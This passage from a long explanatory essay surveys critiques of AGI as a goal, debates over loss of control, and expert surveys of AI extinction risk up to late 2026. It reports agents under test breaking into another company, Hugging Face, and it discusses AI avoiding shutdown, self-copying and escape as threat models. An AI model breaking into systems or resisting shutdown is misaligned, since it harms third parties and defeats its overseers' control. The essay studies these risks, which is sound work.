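Every definition of AGI also involves a choice of values, which the technical-sounding term hides. OpenAI's public definition is based on economically valuable work. But in December 2024, reporters described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a machine that cured a rare disease at a loss would not count toward achieving AGI.

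The vagueness harms the science too. If nobody has said what would count as failure, researchers can present almost any result as a step towards AGI. They chase high benchmark scores, which bring money and prestige, even though a model may have seen the test material in training. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe a "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do. A system meant for every purpose has no standard operating conditions, so engineers can't test it the way they test a bridge, under the loads it will carry.

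Their evidence consists mostly of other scholars' criticisms and cases from history. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which followed hand-written rules. This history supports their advice to spread money across many approaches, but it doesn't show that pursuing AGI in particular leads researchers astray. They concede that they can't rule out a better definition of AGI that would avoid some of these problems, but they doubt it would help much because the term already attracts so much hype.

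People who fear loss of control can accept nearly all of this. A vague goal can still produce a dangerous machine, and regulators can test whether a system breaks into computers without deciding whether it is generally intelligent. Jakub Pachocki made a similar point when he said that AI does not need to surpass every human ability, only enough of them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write about what researchers should aim for, but several rich companies are aiming for AGI regardless.

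### Ideology and marketing

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres asked in a 2024 paper why so many people wanted to build AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology, and longtermism, the view that the distant future has great moral weight.

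Gebru and Torres trace the values behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people who want to build AGI. They say that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the systems' makers evade accountability.

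Some of the historical connections are real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, long before he wrote *Superintelligence*. But these connections don't show that everyone who later adopted one of these ideas adopted the rest.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna put more weight on money. They argue that people who promise paradise and people who warn of extinction are telling versions of the same story, in which the machines are almost all-powerful and their arrival is inevitable. That story attracts investors. It also makes ordinary complaints, about stolen work or a chatbot's bad medical advice, look petty. (An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms.)

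The best reply is that a claim's origins don't determine whether it is true. A person could have repugnant views about who should inherit the future and still be right that nobody can control a superintelligence. Turing worried about thinking machines before there was an AI industry to promote. People with different ideologies now want a prohibition, including union members, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope.

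Marketing is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings, including Jacob Coxon's. It better explains warnings from executives, and Bender and Hanna could add that an established company may profit from rules that burden its smaller rivals. But a warning can be correct even if it benefits the company that gives it.

### Doubts about language models

LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think that large language models, the basis of today's leading systems, can't reach human-level intelligence no matter how much data and computing power companies add.

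A language model writes its answer roughly one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. LeCun has argued that errors must therefore accumulate. If each word has a chance $e$ of sending the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of $n$ words stays on course with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If each word has a 1% chance of error, the chance that an answer contains no errors is about 37% after 100 words and about 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun also thinks text describes the world in too little detail for AI to learn from. Small children learn how objects behave by watching and handling them, and LeCun wants AI that builds a similar internal model of the world and uses it to plan.

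Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. He points to the facts they invent and their basic mistakes in reasoning, and proposes combining the networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

LeCun's formula doesn't account for models correcting their own mistakes. A model that caught and repaired nine errors in ten would have an effective error rate of 0.1%, and its chance of finishing a 1,000-word answer correctly would be back to about 37%. Agents that write software can run it, read the error message and try again. Companies could also use language models to help discover the better designs that LeCun wants. If his own approach worked, it would lead to machines as capable as people, so his doubts about language models are more about how and when such machines will arrive than whether they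 will. Most of his reassurance therefore has to come from his separate argument that such machines would not want to preserve themselves.

### How the arguments fared in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in counted against the reassuring part of the normal-technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it, so the pace of laboratory progress mattered less. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and tests meant to establish whether such a system could be trusted exposed another company to harm.

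The incident supports another part of their case, because better isolation and tighter access rights, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have prevented it.

Some versions of the claim that companies exaggerate AI's powers held up better than others. Fortune reported that some people called the break-in a marketing stunt. That explanation is hard to believe, because the victim was another company and OpenAI had to pause training. An article from the University of Sydney makes the better criticism that people mistake fluent text for a mind and so treat a security incident as an awakening. It calls this "anthropomorphic seduction". The correction is useful, but the argument for loss of control requires only a system that pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, not an awakening. Bender and Hanna could find better support in a podcast released days after OpenAI disclosed the incident,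 in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This weakens the second prediction without refuting it, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out. Persuading an engineer to switch off a safeguard would be a closer test.

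In July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework in a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul and presented new evidence on reliability, according to the transcript in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). An agent that scores 70% on a test might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail 30% of the time on any task. Only the first agent would be useful to a business. His team measured consistency, how well agents handled small changes, whether they detected their own failures, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Over about two years of models, capability rose steeply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

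That is a good reason to expect companies to replace workers slowly. It offers much less protection from a swarm of agents trying to break into something, because only one of them has to succeed. If each of 100 agents had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one got in would be

$$1-0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

(Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and a failed one might alert the defenders.)

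Narayanan's largest concession in the keynote was that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He distinguishes recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, from AI that transforms the economy and from superintelligence, and says that none of them implies another. A laboratory could automate its research and still have to wait 10 to 15 years for clinical trials. He also says that no intelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead.

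His account of software engineering suggests how automated research might disappoint. Coding and debugging were perhaps a third of the job, he says, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI does a fraction $f$ of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as fast. A third gives a speed-up of only 1.5. But if AI research works the same way and AI could do 90% of it, research would go ten times as fast, so much depends on how quickly that fraction is rising.

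*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. The researchers gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists the August essay about this work as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The "yet" is fair, since two case studies can't show how long that will remain true. A month later, Amodei wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The normal-technology forecast could still be right about most of the economy, but it now depends openly on whether AI can do open-ended AI research, which AI companies are trying to make possible.

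LeCun's claim that errors must accumulate has held up less well. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google for exaggerating what its agents had done, but accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. OpenAI's agents later found previously unknown software flaws, which they can't have simply memorised.

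Neither result shows that language models will reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes LeCun, who in September still called them "not a viable path". Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that in the same month Marcus disputed that OpenAI's newest model was AGI. Narayanan also thinks these models are nowhere near the great leaps of scientific creativity, except possibly in narrow areas of mathematics. All three could be right, but the break-in didn't require human-level intelligence.

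The criticism of AGI as a goal has held up best. In July, Altman said humanity was in the singularity, while Narayanan agreed that AGI had arrived in one sense, because existing models could transform the economy once people had spent a couple of decades removing the other obstacles. In September, Marcus denied that the newest model was AGI. No experiment could settle the disagreement, because the three were using different standards.

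Gebru and Torres charge that safety language helps companies evade accountability. The evidence for this is mixed, since Anthropic has let in outside evaluators but most of the companies' promises remain voluntary.

### What each critic would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which means spreading defences through society so that no single failure causes a catastrophe. They suggest early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, and help for defenders who want to use AI to find flaws in their own software. They would counter AI-assisted bioterrorism by strengthening controls on dangerous materials and equipment. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as requiring licences to build powerful models or banning their publication, because it concentrates power in a few companies and a single leaked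 model could defeat it.

In May they explained that a government intervention is "extraordinary", and therefore needs a stronger justification, if it restricts people on the basis of harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

The Sanders–Casar bill has the first feature but lacks the third, since Congress would have to pass it. Whether it has the second depends on the danger. A developer is directly responsible when its own system escapes during a test, but not when a criminal misuses its model. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore weaker against rules meant to prevent loss of control than against rules meant to prevent misuse.

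They also acknowledge that the two sides' remedies conflict. Openly available models and competition between developers would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. They rank voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on their scale of extraordinary measures and call export controls on chips "modest", though they doubt that such controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The blogger oliviahelens, who rejects the label "normal", concedes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that their policy conclusions may still be correct.

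| Critics | What they favour | Where people who fear extinction agree | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Resilience, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Nearly all of it, as a supplement | Bans, licences and limits on open models |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Many specific research goals, with more people helping to choose them | Giving up AGI as the goal; a say for those affected | The paper proposes no ban |
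| Gebru and Torres | Defined tasks for which researchers can develop safety protocols | Specialised tools instead of a general system | Whether the movement's talk of safety is sincere |
| Bender and Hanna | Action on the harms of existing products | Holding companies responsible | Whether warnings of extinction only help the companies |
| LeCun | Research on other designs; open models; rules on uses, not research | Little | Almost any limit on development |
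| Marcus | Research on other designs; a regulator that tests models before release | Outside testing; he signed the 2023 pause letter | How close the danger is |

LeCun and Marcus share many technical doubts but disagree about regulation. Marcus thinks unreliable systems in the hands of careless companies are a good reason to regulate now, however far off superintelligence may be.

Gebru and Torres want almost the same kind of AI as some signatories of FLI's 2025 statement do. They ask researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of one that is supposed to know everything. Narayanan also comes close to the Pro-Human declaration's view when he says that a future in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned. He would prevent that future through rules on how people use AI, while the declaration's supporters would also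 halt the development of superintelligence.

The normal-technology argument also doesn't support opposing all regulation. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on harms generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

To change course later, however, governments would need some way to notice that AI had stopped behaving like a normal technology, and some way to act in time. Clark lists measures that better technical tools could make possible, including sudden intervention in the world's computing power, a halt to the production of advanced chips, and a decision by society not to build machines smarter than people. He writes that society couldn't currently choose to stop the creation of a superintelligence even if it wanted to. Narayanan and Kapoor would dislike the central control that most of these measures involve,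 but until governments have some of them, they can intend to change course but don't yet have a plan for doing so.

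## What AI researchers and forecasters believe about the risk

Experts have never agreed on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues, among other things, whether intelligent machines might one day take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents to later surveys have given percentages ranging from well under 1% to 80%. People often call such an estimate a person's p(doom), but they differ on which disaster and time span it covers.

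### Before ChatGPT

Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 (31%) replied. The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, assuming that HLMI would exist someday. On average, they gave 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

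That average depended a lot on who replied. Attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI and its risks gave 24%, with a response rate of 65%. Bostrom and Müller had organised one of those conferences and hosted the other. The 100 most cited living AI authors gave 8%, with a response rate of 29%, and members of a Greek association of AI researchers gave 6%, with a response rate of only 10%. Weighting the four groups equally would have given an average of 14%.

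AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, tried to avoid this problem by inviting everyone who had published at certain leading conferences. Its first survey, in 2016, covered two machine learning conferences, and about a fifth of those invited replied, according to Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes that were "extremely bad, e.g. human extinction". When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, it added a question about the chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was again 5%.

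The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The others were mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, debated them in teams and revised them.

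The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Both groups answered the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain the gaps. Participants argued for months and could earn money for good forecasts and good reasoning, but the two groups' estimates hardly moved closer together.

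All of these figures predate ChatGPT and the test in which an AI system broke into another company.

### The two large surveys since

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) calls it the largest survey of its kind. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was again 5%. The mean was 16.2% among the 1,321 people who received the question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

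AI Impacts gave everyone else one of two variants at random. One added a 100-year limit, and the other asked about disasters that happen because humans cannot control future AI. The variant about control had the higher median, 10%. This is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many respondents don't have a precise number in mind before they are asked.

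Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported in the journal version that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Many respondents gave some chance to both extremes. Among those who were pessimistic on balance, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% answered. Removing people who had been invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. The median on the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. These answers predate the Hugging Face break-in by a year and a half, so they can't show how it affected expert opinion. AI Impacts also thinks the sample has too few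 researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey draws from.

These researchers worried more about misinformation than about extinction. Among them, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

### How a median of 5% fits a mean of 16%

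Newspapers sometimes report the median and sometimes the mean, which can make one survey look like two that disagree. Suppose that eleven researchers give these answers, in per cent:

$$0,\; 0,\; 1,\; 2,\; 3,\; \mathbf{5},\; 10,\; 15,\; 25,\; 40,\; 75$$

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by eleven:

$$\frac{176}{11} = 16\%.$$

The two highest answers make up almost two thirds of that total. If the most worried researcher had said 99% instead of 75%, the mean would rise to about 18% and the median would not change.

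The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is the risk someone should believe in if they adopted the view of one of the eleven at random. Neither is the correct answer, and neither alone shows that five of the eleven think the risk is 3% or less while two think it is at least 40%.

The same example helps explain why the median appeared to double between 2023 and 2024. If the researcher in the middle changed their answer from 5% to 10% and nobody else changed theirs, the median would double while the mean rose by less than half a percentage point. People like round numbers, so medians tend to jump from 5% to 10%. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents to the three versions of the question gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached it. Researchers had probably become more worried, but the small rise in the mean is a better guide to how much.

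### The date depends on what machines have to do

AI Impacts defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast was an even chance of this by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

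AI Impacts also asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation. The answer was 2116 in 2023, according to Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*. In the 2024 survey it was 2098, 56 years after the date for when machines will be able to do every task.

Taken literally, these two dates are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that outperformed people at every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents might expect people to keep AI out of at least one job, but the survey tells them to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it. Perhaps "occupation" makes people picture a whole job, such as a surgeon's or a lorry driver's, including awkward parts that "task" doesn't bring to mind.

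Anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' forecast should therefore also quote 2098. The difference matters for policy, because a government that could reasonably wait for better evidence if it had 74 years to prepare has to start now if it has only 18.

Müller and Bostrom also observed that predictions about AI tend to be for about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit that pattern, because their forecast date has moved earlier over time. Still, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040 in 2012 and 2013, though for an easier milestone, so the 2042 date is less new than it seems.

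### Surveys and panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing panel of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and asks them for forecasts that can later be checked. For example, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. In late spring 2026 the institute also asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, calls the panel the best attempt it knows of to forecast AI. The article concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds are worryingly high. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading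 AI companies do.

Even careful forecasters can mislead people about what they measured. The institute asked panel members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the mistake. The difference matters because an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid.

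From 1 to 9 October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). More than four in ten thought an AI catastrophe this century was at least 10% likely (Alliancy, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*), though almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Respondents named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years more often than any other risk.

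In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a similar question, about the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others said that the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group refused to give a number because too little is known. Surveys that accept only numbers either leave out people like this third group or make them guess.

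| Survey | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people, 31% of those invited | Existential catastrophe, if HLMI arrives | Mean 18% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | About a fifth of authors at two conferences | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from human-level AI | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers, about 17% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | Median 5% |
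| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | Medians 0.38% and 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers, 15% | As in 2022 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, fielded December 2024 | 1,580 researchers, about 10% replied | As in 2022 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | AI catastrophe this century | Over 40% gave at least 10% |
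| Svenska Dagbladet, November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or similar loss of control before 2050 | From low to 60–80%; some gave no figure |

### Few experts had wanted to stop

Researchers can believe the risk is serious without wanting to halt the work. A panel convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. About 70% disagreed that researchers should stop work aimed at AGI until there was a way to fully control such systems. But 77% said that designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit should take priority over pursuing AGI directly.

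This AAAI survey result counts against the claim that scientists want a ban. It is weaker evidence against a ban on superintelligence, because AAAI asked about AGI and set the very strict condition of full control. AAAI also ran the survey more than a year before OpenAI and Anthropic leaders called for slower development.

In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers were evenly split on the pace of AI development. When asked which global speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share choosing "much slower" was 9%, up from 5% a year earlier.

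In the Cybernews survey, a majority wanted either to slow the development of the most powerful models (nearly 40%) or to pause it temporarily (15.7%). Opinion may have shifted after the summer's break-ins. But the survey's 103 respondents were volunteers for a news site, so it is hard to compare their answers with those of 1,580 respondents from a near-complete list of authors. Worried researchers may also have been keener to take part in October 2026 than ever before.

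A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% can oppose a halt without contradicting themselves. They might think that research is the only way to reduce the risk, that other countries would carry on, or that the benefits justify the gamble, as Bostrom's calculation suggests.

### Why people in the same field disagree

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The first view raises the question of who will misuse AI, and the second raises the question of what goals it will have.

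Field also found that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the argument they were judging, which holds that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Still, 78% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

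Some sceptics might worry if they read more, but their scepticism could also explain why they haven't, since a person who finds the subject implausible has little reason to learn its vocabulary. AI Impacts found a weaker pattern in its much larger sample. In its *FAQ*, lead researcher Katja Grace reports that people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the median for all respondents. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament had also spent months hearing the arguments from people who believed them, and most remained unconvinced.

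Researchers also disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, reports that the field is divided over the risks, the timing and even the possibility of recursive improvement. Narayanan's reassurance holds only if recursive improvement doesn't cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so a person's view on this question can explain much of their risk estimate.

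### Did the worried researchers answer more often?

The headline of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is a common complaint about the AI Impacts surveys. Most people invited to take the surveys don't reply, and those who do may be unusually worried. A low response rate alone doesn't show how large that bias is. If everyone who ignored the December 2024 invitation would have answered zero, the true median would be zero.

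Grace gives good reasons to doubt that concern about AI risk strongly skewed who responded. The 2023 survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, so that people without strong opinions would also take part. About 95% of those who started answering finished the survey, so the questions about extinction did not drive many people away. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample.

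A moderate bias could remain, but it wouldn't change the basic picture. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. They made up 51% of the 2024 respondents, so their true share would be

$$\frac{0.51/2}{0.51/2+0.49} \approx 34\%.$$

About a third of the field would still think that there was at least a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction.

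The bias could also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average but gave higher estimates of the risk.

Selection bias can distort a survey that does nothing to prevent it. Before a Harvard event on AI and existential risk, organisers asked the audience a similar question. The median answer was about 50%, but the audience had chosen to spend their time on the subject.

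### What counts as a catastrophe

A more serious weakness, which Grace accepts, is that nobody knows exactly what the respondents had in mind. "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could mean that AI rules over people, or that most of humanity has lost any say in its future to a few companies. Grace thinks many respondents may have pictured something other than extinction, so a headline about a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity can mislead.

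Other surveys use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. But a catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Reading these figures as estimates of extinction risk would greatly exaggerate how worried experts are.

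Small probabilities are also hard to express. Karger and colleagues, who wrote the report on the Persuasion Tournament, tested this on a separate group. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction came out nearly a million times lower. Perhaps people who say 5% mean only "unlikely, but not impossible". Grace doubts that this explains her results, because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and many of her respondents gave 10% or more. She also points out that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. The experiment would be worth repeating with AI researchers.

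### Are the numbers worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a record of past superintelligences or a theory that predicts what one would do. The estimates therefore rest on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that AI researchers or professional forecasters have special knowledge of this question.

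A good record on elections or wars doesn't help much, because it can't show whether a forecaster is accurate about very rare events. Imagine two forecasters who each consider 100 unrelated disasters. One gives every disaster a 1% chance and the other gives every disaster 0.1%. If none of them happens, the first forecaster would have expected that result with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%,$$

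and the second with probability $0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$. A perfect record of nothing going wrong favours the second forecaster by only about two and a half to one, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

The forecasters' record on AI is also poor. In 2022, superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's early results and found no clear link between people's accuracy so far and the extinction risk they expected. So the experts' better forecast about mathematics doesn't show that their 3% estimate of extinction risk is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

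Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She calls them rough estimates and would rather people respond with more careful analysis than act on the exact figures. But she argues that even unreliable answers can refute the old claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. She adds that a government that decides to do nothing is also betting on a guess about the future, without stating it.

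Both replies seem right, and they are compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. The surveys can't justify a rule that depends on whether the risk is 5% or 10%, or a claim that the risk is too small to consider. Narayanan and Kapoor's own suggestion that the true risk might be zero isn't based on any better measurements.

Agreement between estimates isn't always extra evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers, when asked the AI Impacts question, gave the same median answer as the human researchers in the 2024 survey. The paper warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, including the published surveys, so 241 matching answers may provide little more evidence than one. People read those surveys too, and three professors from the same university probably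 didn't form their views independently.

### Estimates from individuals

The most quoted figures come from well-known individuals who were not chosen to represent their field. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that it would not be unreasonable to put the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years at 10%. He was responding to the kind of figure that Hubinger had just given, and he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was calling someone else's guess reasonable, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of his own.

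Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, interviewed both for a series. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, acknowledges that they aren't representative, and had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. Nate Soares gives no percentage but considers the death of every human the most likely outcome.

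These people may disagree less than it seems, because they aren't all talking about the same period. If the risk were 10% in every decade until 2100, the total would be

$$1-0.9^{7.4} \approx 54\%,$$

which is close to Irving's coin toss. The risk probably wouldn't stay constant, since people who survived the arrival of superintelligence might be much safer afterwards. But a p(doom) without a date is hard to compare with anything.

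Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove wrong. Hinton's forecast of a 10% chance of extinction fails that test, because if humanity survives the decade he can say that survival was always the likelier outcome, and extinction would leave nobody to check the forecast.

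### Evidence that would narrow the range

Khlaaf's test is easier to apply to the steps behind an estimate. After the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them which events before 2030 would change their minds. At the end, the median worried participant still put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at about 0.1%. The most useful question the group found was whether independent evaluators would discover an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A clear answer would have closed only a small part of the gap, because much of the disagreement was about how fast the world changes and how well people respond to danger.

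The Hugging Face agents met only part of that description, since OpenAI could still shut them down.

A single alarming discovery might not bring the two sides together. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and a worried researcher puts it at 50%, and evaluators then find something five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. If both update correctly, the sceptic moves to about 5% and the researcher to about 83%, which widens the gap between them in percentage points. A reassuring result of the same strength would move the researcher down to about 17% and the sceptic to about 0.2%.

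The best candidates for evidence that could change people's risk estimates are repeated tests of whether safety fixes last. Developers could correct a harmful behaviour in one model, build a much stronger model by the same method, and let outside evaluators check whether the behaviour returns when the new model has no sign that anyone is testing it. If the fixes held over several generations, people with high estimates would have less reason to expect the next one to fail, while repeated failures would make it much harder to maintain that ordinary engineering will be enough.

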